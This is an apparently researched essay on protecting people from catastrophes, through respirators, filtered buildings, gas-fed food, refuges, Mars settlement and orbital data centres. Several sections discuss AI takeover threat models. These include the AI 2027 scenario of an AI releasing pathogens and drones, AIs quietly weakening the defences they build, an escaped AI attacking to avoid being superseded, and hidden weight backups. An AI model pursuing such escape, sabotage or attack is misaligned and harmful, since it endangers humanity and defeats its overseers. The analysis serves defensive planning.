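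The price is low on any estimate. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, had paid about $50 for his mask. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that mass production could bring this down to $10, and hopes for $5. A $10 mask that lasts 20 years costs 50 cents per person a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a price of $20 to $40, with a shelf life of often ten years for the mask and typically five for the filters, and puts the cost to an employer at around $3 per worker a year. Protecting eight billion people would cost $4 billion a year at 50 cents each, or $24 billion at $3 each. Snyder-Beattie says the United States alone spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence.

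Governments have mostly stockpiled disposable masks instead of reusable respirators. In 2022 the American national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that these would last 50 million essential workers only about ten days at one a day, while a reusable respirator could last a worker the whole pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has urged the government to stockpile reusable respirators, and estimates that each one can replace hundreds of disposable ones.

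By late 2026 there was little sign that it had done so on a large scale. Snyder-Beattie knew of only one big order, from the US Defense Department. In June 2026 the Defense Health Agency's *Market Research for Vendor-Managed Inventory of Pandemic PPE and Medical Supplies* (2026) asked companies about supplying up to nine million masks, but these were N95s and the notice was not an order. ASPR, the federal agency that runs the national stockpile, gives priority to specialised medicines and supplies, many of which are hard to buy commercially (*Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions*, 2026). It is helping states and localities to store ordinary supplies themselves, and its *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* reports that a growing number have stocks that include protective equipment. No government seems to have bought a reusable respirator for every resident.

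### Clean air indoors

For a disease that passes only between people, Snyder-Beattie thinks respirators alone would be enough for a while, since people can take them off at home. If a bacterium lived in soil and blew in through windows, people would also need buildings with clean air in which to eat and sleep.

One method is to fill the air with an invisible vapour of propylene glycol or triethylene glycol. Theatres use propylene glycol in fog machines, and gas companies use triethylene glycol to process natural gas, so factories already make both in large quantities. The vapour seems to kill germs by drying them out and damaging their outer membranes. People can breathe it because their lungs are already wet, though Snyder-Beattie would like more studies of long exposure. A humidifier or even a soaked towel could spread it.

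He told 80,000 Hours that experiments in military barracks in the 1940s cut airborne germs by a factor of about 10,000, which he regards as close to the best case. Air moves in and out of real buildings, and he expects a reduction of about 30 times. A simple model shows why ventilation matters so much. Suppose outside air replaces the air in a room a times an hour, and the vapour kills germs at a rate of k an hour. The concentration indoors then settles at

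a / (a + k)

of the concentration outdoors. With one air change an hour, a 30-fold reduction requires k = 29. If wind raises the air changes to five an hour, the same vapour gives only about a sevenfold reduction.

Filters protect people better if a fan blows filtered air into the building, because the slightly higher pressure makes air leak outwards through the cracks. Laboratories already keep mice without working immune systems alive in rooms like this. Snyder-Beattie says about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and that people might make filters from the fibreglass insulation in their walls. He calls this a plan on paper. One researcher had spent a small part of their time on it, and nobody had tested whether ordinary families could seal a house this way and live in it for months.

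Work on air cleaning has attracted money for more everyday reasons. *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) announced a $500 million philanthropic fund in June 2026 for air cleaning and for products that prevent many respiratory infections at once.

### Buying time for a cure

Early detection matters most for a disease that spreads silently and kills later. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that Snyder-Beattie's programme funds, reads the genetic material in sewage from more than 20 American sites and looks for viruses that nobody was testing for. When he spoke, the team expected to be able to detect a new virus before it had infected 1% of the population. If cases tripled every week, 1% would become 81% in four weeks, so the warning would help only people who already had masks. Detecting the virus at 0.1% would give about two more weeks of warning and cost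 about ten times as much.

A new disease can spread faster than a vaccine can be developed. An international programme aims to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new disease, but the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected around 80% of China's population in about six weeks. Masks and clean air could protect people until a vaccine is ready if they slowed the spread enough.

A cure might also be much harder to find for a biological weapon than for a natural disease. Researchers in Australia added a single gene to mousepox, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. HIV attacks the cells that a vaccine relies on, and there is still no HIV vaccine after about 40 years of work. Antibiotics would also run out. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all American production, including drugs for farm animals, could supply daily doses to only about 10% of Americans.

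He is more hopeful about the long run. Anything that copies itself has to take in food and run delicate machinery, so there should be some molecule that jams the machinery without harming people, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Better AI could design many such molecules at once. He calls this speculation and doesn't expect the technology to be ready within the two and a half years he allows for the rest of the plan. Without a cure, if a germ never left the environment, people would always depend on their filters, and a long power cut could kill them.

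### Islands, submarines and bunkers

Other proposals protect fewer people more thoroughly. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries as refuges from an extreme pandemic, and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. New Zealand partly tested the idea when it closed its border that March. It kept COVID-19 out of most of the country for most of the next 18 months, with help from imported fuel, medicines and, eventually, vaccines. An island that lost its trading partners would have to make these itself or go without.

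Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green have proposed using remote islands and converted nuclear submarines as refuges. A nuclear submarine makes its own air and fresh water, and can stay submerged for about three months before the food runs out. Its crew could avoid the worst of the fallout from a nuclear war, but would not outlast a nuclear winter. Most submariners are men, and a crew of 150 is near the bottom of Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 people for a viable population.

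Switzerland has the best-known national shelter system, with about nine million places, more than one for each resident. They are mostly in concrete basements with blast doors and filtered ventilation. The Swiss designed them for war, and people could stay in them for days or perhaps a couple of weeks. This suits nuclear fallout, whose radiation falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. After two weeks, it is roughly a thousandth of what it was after one hour. The shelters would be much less useful against a disease that was still spreading outside when the food ran out.

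The philosopher Nick Beckstead was sceptical of purpose-built refuges in a 2015 article. Submarines, government bunkers and remote communities already offer some of the same protection, and a new refuge would make the difference only in a narrow range of disasters, those that killed nearly everyone else but still let the occupants come out and rebuild. An AI that searched for survivors would narrow the range further. Refuges on Earth still compare well with settling Mars. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the cartoonist and author Zach Weinersmith says that anyone who wants a surviving pocket of humanity should "dig a hole or put a city underwater", either of which would be far easier.

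### Food without harvests

People in filtered buildings would still starve if the crops died. Snyder-Beattie's team asked a researcher to assume that every crop dies at the worst point in the harvest cycle and that nobody can ever grow another. The researcher found that the United States could still feed its whole population for 500 years with bacteria that live on natural gas. Companies already grow such bacteria as fish food. The scheme would take about 15% of American gas production, 6% of the country's electricity and perhaps $500 billion of new equipment, or roughly $1,500 per person.

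The calculated figure of 500 years is close to the limit of what American gas could support. Using 15% of today's production each year for that long would consume nearly all the gas officially estimated to be recoverable with current technology, so people would have to stop burning it for almost everything else. The more immediate difficulty is building the equipment. Snyder-Beattie estimates that American food stocks, including grain meant for animals, would last about 18 months. Many European countries have closer to six months' worth, and poorer countries generally have less food and less gas. ALLFED, a research group that studies how to feed everyone after a catastrophe, has studied stopgaps such as turning wood into sugar.

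| Protection | What it stops | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirator | Airborne germs and fallout dust | About six months per set of filters |
| Filtered building | Germs in outside air | While the fans have power and the filters last |
| Closed island | Diseases that people carry | Months to years, unless the disease also travels by wind or in birds |
| Nuclear submarine | Fallout and disease | About three months |
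| Swiss-type shelter | Blast, fallout and gas | Days to about two weeks |
| Gas-fed bacteria | Loss of crops or sunlight | Centuries in theory, if the gas and electricity continue |

### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario with an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen diseases that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones find the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

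In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. By that point in the scenario, AI is curing cancer and ageing. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

He suggests that better air could cut transmission to a quarter, instant warning of infection to a third of what remained, and a general boost to the immune system by another third. Together these reduce it by a factor of

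4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin rounds this to a 10- to 20-fold reduction and thinks it would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. An 18-fold reduction would only just stop measles, since an infected person infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and with a 10-fold reduction it would still spread. These figures also assume that nearly everyone has all three defences. A disease with an R of 3 leaves much more room for error, because even a fourfold reduction would end the epidemic. Buterin adds that constant genetic monitoring would make it hard for a silent disease to reach the whole world unnoticed.

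He says these measures don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks neither would let an AI win as suddenly as the scenario describes. He also lists three conditions. Local authorities, not puppets of the leading AI, must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack all of their defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He is unusually optimistic about defending against hacking, because developers with very capable AI could find the flaws in important software before releasing it.

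### Objections from AI 2027's author and others

The replies to *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* mostly dispute those conditions. Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with an aligned AI could stop any particular attack, given time to prepare. His scenario has no such rival, because the first superhuman AIs are unaligned and the companies behind them have merged with or crushed their competitors. The researcher Abram Demski adds that the AIs planning the attack would also be the ones building the defensive technology, and they could make poor versions of any defense that threatened to stop them.

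Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought people might notice if an AI were leaving out good defences. A company could ask its AI and human experts separately for the 50 most promising defences, and become suspicious if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle the question, since people rarely agree on whether a powerful organisation is acting in bad faith or just has different priorities. Buying respirators in 2026 would avoid most of this dispute, because they would work whether or not an AI is honest in 2030.

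Another commenter, Viliam, pointed out that an AI could combine attacks. It could infect most people, poison the water supply and send drones after the few who owned good filters. Snyder-Beattie also considers combined attacks one of his plan's main weaknesses. The Soviet Union planned to use biological weapons after nuclear ones, when hospitals and power stations would already be in ruins. Respirators kept at home should still work and would help against fallout, but a building's air filters would stop working without electricity.

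The four-pillar plan is also weak against repeated attacks, because it assumes that somebody stops the attacker after the first release. Snyder-Beattie thinks this assumption is fairly safe if the attacker is a state or a terrorist group, which the rest of the world would turn on, but less safe if it is an AI hidden on many servers. A new germ every month would defeat one treatment after another, but it would be less effective against masks and filters, which catch particles regardless of the germ's genes.

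AI may also help attackers more than defenders. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) argues that AI tools for designing pathogens can improve as fast as computing does, while factories still make filters and masks at the usual speed. Snyder-Beattie similarly argues that a weaker AI that only has to design a pathogen might finish before a stronger AI that has to supply a country with protective equipment. This difference in speed is the best argument for making the equipment early.

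Even a successful defence might save people's lives without saving their influence. Kokotajlo grants that good countermeasures could prevent a sudden massacre, but says that a country such as France would then have to beat an army of robots made in the United States and China. Masks can't defeat such an army, but they can remove the AI's option of killing nearly everyone with almost no effort or losses, which is the part of its advantage that comes from human fragility.

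### Making an attack less attractive

Buterin thinks people don't need a clean victory, because an AI that already has a strong position may decide not to risk an attack that would probably at least partly fail. Snyder-Beattie calls this deterrence by denial. It discourages an attack by making it less likely to succeed, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens the attacker with punishment. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea as the framework for its recommendations on American biosecurity.

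Suppose an AI values complete control at 1 and destruction at 0, and expects a value of v if it doesn't attack. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success, p, is greater than v. An AI that expects to get 80% of what it wants by trading and waiting (v = 0.8) would attack if p were 0.9, but defences that lowered p to 0.5 would deter it. Like dependence on people, good defences deter an AI less if it expects its developers to delete it soon, because v is then close to zero.

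Snyder-Beattie worries about a desperate AI, perhaps one that has escaped from a laboratory and knows that other companies will soon build something stronger. Killing most of humanity might be its only chance of stopping them, even if the odds are poor. Defences probably wouldn't prevent such an attack, but they would still save lives. They deter only an AI that knows about them and believes they work, which is a reason to test them in public.

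### Whether machines are cheaper to protect

Protecting a person costs far more than protecting an agent's weights, because each person needs their own mask and meals. A disk that holds a two-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars at most, so hiding 1,000 copies around the world would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and only one copy would have to survive.

The running copies are a closer comparison. By NVIDIA's figures, a megawatt of its newest chips can serve about 61,400 agents. A data centre costs very roughly $10 million per megawatt to build, excluding the chips. If metal shielding against an electromagnetic pulse added 5%, it would cost $500,000 per megawatt, or about $8 per agent, close to the $10 that Snyder-Beattie expects a respirator to cost. The 5% is only an assumption, and shielding and respirators guard against different dangers. But this suggests that people's disadvantage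 doesn't come mainly from the price of the first layer of protection.

The later layers of protection cost more for both people and AI agents. A person who can no longer rely on farms needs a share of a food factory, at about $1,500 per person. An agent that can no longer rely on the grid needs a share of a private power station, and eventually of a chip industry whose plants each cost tens of billions of dollars and are too large to put in a bunker. An attacker might therefore find it easier to cut off the supply of replacement machines than to destroy the existing ones.

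For now, some spending protects both people and AI agents. Snyder-Beattie would give a limited stock of masks to essential workers first, including the staff of power plants and waterworks. Until robots can do those jobs, a respirator for a power plant engineer also protects the agents that run on the plant's electricity.

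## Moving people and computers into space

With masks, bunkers and food factories, everyone is still on Earth, where a planet-wide disaster could reach them. A settlement on Mars or the Moon would put some people out of reach, and supporters often call such settlements insurance against human extinction. People can send computers into space too, and a few AI chips are already in orbit.

How much a settlement would help depends on more than the size of the danger. Let p be the chance that a hazard kills everyone on Earth, h the chance that the same hazard also destroys the settlement, and s the chance that the settlement can survive without Earth if the hazard misses it. The settlement lowers the risk of extinction by

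p × s × (1 − h)

If p is 1%, s is 0.9 and h is zero, the risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the settlement depends on cargo from Earth, s is close to zero and the risk stays at about 1%, however many people live there. The risk also hardly changes if the hazard can travel between worlds, because h is then close to 1.

### The case for settlement as insurance

Jason Matheny explained in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) why even a small cut in extinction risk could be worth a great deal. He assumed that humanity could otherwise last another 1.6 million years with ten billion people alive at a time, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life in total. He also assumed a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid would kill everyone this century, and a $20 billion defence system that would halve that chance. On average, the system would save eight billion years of life, at $2.50 each.

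The same arithmetic could justify a settlement. If one cost a trillion dollars and lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, each year of life saved would cost about $63. If it lowered the risk by one in a thousand, the cost would be about six cents. But any cheaper way of lowering the risk by as much would be better value. In 2022 NASA crashed a probe into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, so people may learn to deflect asteroids long before anyone on Mars could outlive an impact on Earth.

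*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, is a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, who had argued that space settlements would be likely to fight one another. Ćirković argues that a species confined to one planet can't survive indefinitely. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. That is a good reason to settle space eventually, but there is plenty of time to do it.

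Ord is more cautious about the next few centuries. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that spreading to other planets protects people only from hazards that strike each planet independently. War or disease on one planet raises the risk to the others, and he thinks an unaligned AI that took over one planet would probably take over the rest.

### Radiation, gravity and birth

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field stop most of the radiation from the Sun and exploded stars. Doctors measure the long-term risk from radiation in sieverts, which adjust the dose in gray for how much harm each kind of radiation does. NASA's Curiosity rover recorded about 1.8 millisieverts a day on its way to Mars and about 0.65 a day on the surface. At those rates, a six-month journey gives a traveller about 330 millisieverts, and each year in the open on Mars adds about 240, roughly a hundred times the natural annual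 dose on Earth. NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career, which an unprotected settler would pass about 14 months after landing.

Soil can block most of this radiation. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) that holding the dose from cosmic rays on Mars to 10 millisieverts a year takes about 6.3 tonnes of cover per square metre, which is some four metres of loose soil. Someone who spent 5% of their time outside, a little over an hour a day, would still receive about 21 millisieverts a year. Settlers could therefore avoid most of the radiation, but they would have to live almost entirely underground.

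Low gravity is harder to avoid. Gravity on Mars is 38% as strong as on Earth, and on the Moon it is 17% as strong. Astronauts in orbit who don't exercise lose 1% or more of the bone in their hips each month, so those on the International Space Station exercise for about two hours a day to limit the loss. Nobody knows whether Martian gravity would prevent this loss, because the longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon. In one set of mouse experiments, the weakest gravity that preserved certain measures of muscle was 67% of Earth's. Turyshev treats this result as a reason for more experiments, not as a limit for people.

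A rotating habitat could replace gravity by pressing people against its outer wall. The acceleration at radius r is ω²r, where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second. At two turns a minute, ω is about 0.21, so matching Earth's gravity requires a radius of 224 metres. Faster rotation would allow a smaller habitat but make more people dizzy. No one has built a rotating habitat anywhere near this size.

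The largest gap in knowledge is about children. No woman has been pregnant in space, and no mammal has gone from conception to birth there. A Japanese team reported in 2023 that mouse embryos thawed on the space station had developed for four days, but this is little evidence about a nine-month human pregnancy, and no evidence about whether a child who grew up on Mars could have healthy children. Finding out would mean putting children at risk without their consent.

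A settlement without births, like a research base, lasts only as long as ships keep bringing people. *Mars Colonization*, a 2018 review, says success depends on the early settlers having enough viable children, with newcomers from Earth becoming a secondary source of residents. Even if pregnancy proved safe, each child would add to the air, food and shielded living space the settlement needs.

### Air, water and food in a closed space

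In September 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona with soil, crops, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean, for two years. Over the first 16 months the oxygen in their air fell from 21% to about 14%, which felt like living above 4,000 metres. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally turn that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's bare concrete absorbed much of it. The managers had to pump in oxygen from outside. The crew grew more than 80% of their food but were often hungry and lost a lot of weight.

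Biosphere 2 was a first attempt, and later designers know to account for reactions between the air and the concrete. More generally, a small closed system has little spare air or water to make up for a mistake. Biosphere 2 also had the advantages of outside electricity, normal gravity and a nearby hospital.

The International Space Station keeps its crew alive with machines instead of a miniature ecosystem. In 2023 NASA announced that the station had reached its goal of recovering 98% of the crew's water, including sweat and urine. If 1,000 settlers each used four litres a day for drinking and washing, the unrecovered 2% would come to about 29 tonnes a year, which they could replace with water from Martian ice. Food and spare parts are harder to supply. Nearly all the station's food comes from Earth, and so do the pumps and filters that clean its water.

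Turyshev gives a simple formula for how long a settlement can last without deliveries. For each essential item, the formula divides the usable stock by the net amount lost each year. The settlement lasts only until the first item runs out, so one with ten years of food and two years of spare air filters lasts two years. Extra food doesn't help, and neither does spare steel, because steel can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst.

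Breakdowns use up stocks too. If the plant that cleans waste water stops for ten days in every 35, it must treat 35 days of water in the remaining 25, so it needs 1.4 times its normal capacity. Without that extra capacity, a bigger storage tank would only delay the shortage. The time available for repairs ranges from minutes for a leak in the wall to months for a failed crop.

### How many settlers are enough

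The lowest estimate of how many people a Mars colony needs is 22, from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023). The paper simulated 28 years of a mining colony, giving each settler a set of skills and one of four personality types. Accidents and quarrels caused stress that wore people down. A colony counted as stable if it kept at least ten people, apart from short dips. A group of 22 succeeded, but groups of 26 and 38 failed, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. All the groups that started with more than 50 people were stable.

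Those colonists received food from Earth every 78 weeks, unless a shipment failed. The model therefore tests whether a small crew can keep functioning on food sent from outside, as crews in Antarctica do. It gives no information about s, the chance of surviving without Earth.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asks the harder question of what happens if all help stops. His test is whether the settlers have enough hours to do all the work that keeps them alive, from farming and smelting iron to raising babies. Larger groups save time by sharing. If one person needs r hours a year for a task, each member of a group of n people needs

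r / n^α

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well people can share the task. For running an oxygen plant he sets α at 0.7, so a hundred people each spend a twenty-fifth of the time that one person alone would need. For farming α is only 0.3 and the saving is fourfold, because more people eat more food. Adding up all the tasks, Salotti finds that 110 people would be enough.

His published inputs don't quite produce that answer. Salotti counts 31.25% of everyone's time as available for work, which gives about 250 people for his list of tasks. The percentage looks like a mistake. If people rest, eat and wash for ten hours in 24, and a quarter of them can't work, about 44% of the time is left, and the same list gives a little over 90 people. These corrections matter less than the guesses behind the list, since his estimate of the time needed to make metal ranges from about 1,800 to 9,400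 hours. He also assumes that people could make solar cells and spacesuits on Mars without computers or robots, which nobody has done on Earth.

*Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey's much higher estimate that long-term survival requires at least 5,000 people. The figure for any one settlement depends on which of its needs the model includes. Marin and Beluffi's 98 people can avoid inbreeding, but their program doesn't account for the people needed to repair the air supply.

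In Turyshev's example, a Mars settlement of 1,000 residents growing by 1% a year needs about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per person each year, or about 1,800 tonnes in total. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, when the planets line up, so bringing all of it from Earth would take about 39 ships each departure season, each carrying 100 tonnes. Making the equipment on Mars would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, and the extra power stations and factories would also need maintenance.

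In a smaller example, a settlement that needs 100 tonnes of goods a year imports 1,000 tonnes over ten years. A pilot factory that takes three years to start up cuts this to 419 tonnes, but the settlers still depend on shipments from Earth. Turyshev thinks people could test habitats and small factories of this kind within 10 to 20 years. He says nobody yet knows when a population could continue without Earth.

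### The Weinersmiths' objection

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith began the research for *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts of space settlement and finished it as sceptics. They point out that even after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would have breathable air, normal gravity, oceans and soil without the toxic salts found on Mars. A shelter dug on Earth, as Zach Weinersmith suggests, would therefore be much easier to live in than a town on Mars.

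The comparison is convincing for natural disasters and most wars, but less convincing for a danger that persists on Earth, such as mirror bacteria in the soil. The bacteria might enter a bunker through a crack, so builders would need to seal it almost as carefully as a Martian habitat, which has to keep its air in. They could still protect far more people on Earth for the same money, because moving cargo would be cheap and gravity would be normal.

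The Weinersmiths recommend decades of research on birth and closed ecosystems, followed by a large settlement instead of a series of tiny ones. That order makes sense if the purpose is to help humanity survive, because a small base that depends on Earth adds almost nothing to the chance of that. However, a small base may be the only place to learn how people cope with Martian gravity.

### Computers in orbit

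Computers need fewer things than people do, and companies are already testing them in orbit. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one NVIDIA H100 in November 2025 and ran one of Google's models on it. Google launched its own satellite on 1 October 2026, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and holds four of Google's AI chips, a type that had already survived a proton beam on the ground. The launch was also a hazard, because some parts of a satellite experience forces of 50 to 100 times gravity on the way up, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*.

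Larger projects are still only plans. Google intends to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the link between them. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Google has since booked a heavy rocket. Starcloud has raised $250 million, but Dina (2026) expects in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that the company will have trouble booking launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 in 2028. China's state media have announced plans for an industrial "Space Cloud" by 2030.

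SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved up to one million of its Starmind satellites. They are 70 to 75 metres in size, in orbits 500 to 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). NVIDIA announced their computers a week later (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). SpaceX hopes to begin in 2028, but its legal deadlines are looser: one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The approval leaves open whether SpaceX has to launch all million (Newsweek, 2026, *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*). SpaceX now has about 11,000 satellites of all kinds in orbit.

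The reason to put computers in space is sunlight. A satellite that orbits above the line between day and night hardly ever enters Earth's shadow, so it needs no heavy batteries. A 400-watt solar panel that averages about 80 watts on a sunny roof would produce roughly 540 watts in that orbit almost all the time, because there would be no night or clouds and no air to dim the sunlight. A copy of Kimi K3 on 16 chips would need about 21 of these panels in orbit, compared with 140 on the ground.

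Getting rid of heat is harder because a satellite can only radiate it. A 1.1-gigawatt data centre like Amazon's in New Carlisle would need about 1.6 square kilometres of radiator at 60°C in orbit, and more than twice that area of solar panels. Google's test satellite can run its chips for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, and its radiators are among its heaviest parts. Travis Beals, who leads the project, told NPR that he doesn't expect orbital computing to become cheaper than computing on the ground within five years.

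Technicians also can't walk in and replace a failed chip in orbit. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that repairs there might be 10 or even 100 times as costly and complex. At the failure rate of 9% a year that David Bader gives for AI chips on the ground, 38% would have failed after five years. If Starmind satellites lasted five years, the mission length Google plans for, SpaceX would have to launch about 550 a day to keep a million working. Chips in orbit therefore depend on Earth even more than chips on the ground do. If launches stopped, most of the fleet would fail within a decade or so.

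Low orbit doesn't provide much separation either, because one event can affect many satellites. In February 2022 a solar storm warmed and thickened the upper atmosphere, and the extra drag brought down 38 of 49 satellites that SpaceX had launched the day before. Dead satellites are another shared danger. If 1% of a million satellites failed, 10,000 satellites that nobody could steer would cross the paths of the others, and fragments from one collision can cause another.

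### Which hazards stop at Earth

The table assumes that a settlement, whether of people or machines, can already survive without cargo. A settlement that still needs cargo would not survive any disaster that stopped the launches.

| Hazard | People on another world | Computers on another world |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid hits Earth | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Nuclear war on Earth | Out of reach unless someone attacks them too | Same |
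| Plague that shows symptoms early | Out of reach if they turn ships away | No direct harm |
| Plague that stays silent for years | Passengers may bring it | No direct harm |
| Flaw in shared software | May stop the air and water supply | May stop every connected copy |
| Hostile AI | Can follow by radio or ship | Can follow by radio or ship |

Distance works well as a quarantine. The voyage to Mars takes six to nine months, so passengers carrying a disease that causes illness within weeks would fall ill on the way, and the settlers could refuse to let the ship dock. A disease that stayed hidden for eight years, as HIV typically does, could travel on three or four successive fleets before anyone knew it existed. Protection would then depend more on detection than on distance. If laboratories on Earth found the disease before the next launch window, the settlement would have up to 26 months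 in which nobody could arrive.

Software travels much faster than people do. In 2024 NASA's Psyche probe sent data to Earth by laser at 25 megabits a second from 226 million kilometres away, about the average distance to Mars. At that speed, all of Kimi K3 would arrive in six days. Settlers on Mars could refuse unknown files, but a town that gets its software updates from Earth can't easily refuse all files. The town would also be unusually easy to harm because computers would control its air, whereas people on Earth can still breathe when their computers fail.

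An AI could also send robots, and it might have years to prepare them. The settlement would have some warning and be well placed to watch for anything approaching, but h would still be high for an AI attack, because AI is the only hazard in the table that searches for survivors.

### Which side gains first

Backups of AI agents are the easiest things to send into space. In March 2025 a lander took the company Lonestar's eight-terabyte drive to the Moon, with enough room for five copies of the AI model Kimi K3. The lander fell on its side and soon lost power, but a later lander could carry the same data on an equally light drive. People have no equivalent, since even a frozen embryo needs a womb and someone to raise the child.

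Running copies of AI agents will probably move to space next, in low orbit, where they add computing power but little independence. A machine settlement that could survive without Earth is much further off. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, points out that machines don't need a world like Earth and could begin by importing precise parts while making heavy, simple ones from local rock. Chips would probably be the last parts they stopped importing. Potapov suggests Mars as a possible site because it has carbon, water ice and metals, and considers the project feasible over several decades to a century. His estimate assumes much better robots and planning than exist today.

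People would need most of what those machines need, including power stations, factories and repair. They would also need air, food, shielding and the ability to have healthy children. Salotti describes settlers who live without computer chips, but this relies on an untested assumption. Machines will therefore probably become independent of Earth before people do, and moving into space will probably widen the gap in vulnerability between them at first.

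Moving into space could also take away people's current advantage over digital agents, the ability to live without industry. On Mars, a person who loses electricity soon loses heat and air, so people and digital agents would depend on the same machinery.

The gap could narrow again if the robots that made machines independent also built homes for people in space. An aligned AI would have a reason to build them and might do it faster than human engineers. If people and digital agents both lived on several self-sufficient worlds, an asteroid or a war on one world would pose little threat to either group's survival, but an enemy able to travel between all the worlds could still defeat both.

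## Attack and defence between settlements in space

An enemy from another world has to cross a great distance, and both sides have to wait for news. According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Mars is between 54.6 and 401 million kilometres from Earth, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Light and radio take about 3 to 22 minutes to cover that distance. Someone on Earth who aims a laser at a ship near Mars sees the ship as it was up to 22 minutes earlier, and the beam takes up to another 22 minutes to arrive.

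By then the ship may have moved, although a town on Mars couldn't. If the ship can accelerate at a thousandth of Earth's gravity, it could be 35 kilometres from the expected spot after 44 minutes. When the planets are closest, the whole delay is about six minutes and the ship could be only 650 metres away. But the attacker also has trouble keeping the beam narrow. Even at that distance, a perfect ten-metre mirror would spread an infrared beam over about 13 kilometres, so a useful weapon would need a mirror hundreds of metres wide.

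Solid weapons give much more warning. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, calculates that an object moving at 240,000 miles an hour would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance between Mars and Earth. Anders Sandberg, who studies humanity's long-term future, thinks distance makes people safer once they have spread out far enough, but not in Earth orbit, where everything is close together.

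Writers on military space disagree about whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage even in Earth orbit. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking favour the attacker. An article in Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to the defender. Both could be right, since one expensive satellite is much easier to destroy than thousands of cheap ones.

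### Asteroids as weapons

An attacker might save energy by steering an object that is already moving. In the early 1990s, some American weapons scientists wanted to develop nuclear explosives that could push dangerous asteroids off course. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

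They calculated, for example, that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on course to hit Earth in 2070. A rock one kilometre wide, moving at a typical 20 kilometres a second, carries roughly 60,000 megatons of energy, so an attacker could release about a thousand times the energy of the bombs. About 100 asteroids of that size were then known to cross Earth's orbit, and one of them would be suitable about once a century. If all of the roughly 2,000 were known, an attacker might need to wait only a few years.

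Sagan and Ostro estimated that natural impacts that would devastate the whole world happen once every 500,000 years or so on average. Deflection technology that prevented every one of them would still do more harm than good if people used it to cause such impacts more often than that. They recommended finding the asteroids first and developing deflection only if one proved dangerous, because there would probably be decades or more of warning. Astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids near Earth and expect none of them to hit it in the next century. That strengthens the case for waiting, although NASA has already tested deflection on a small asteroid.

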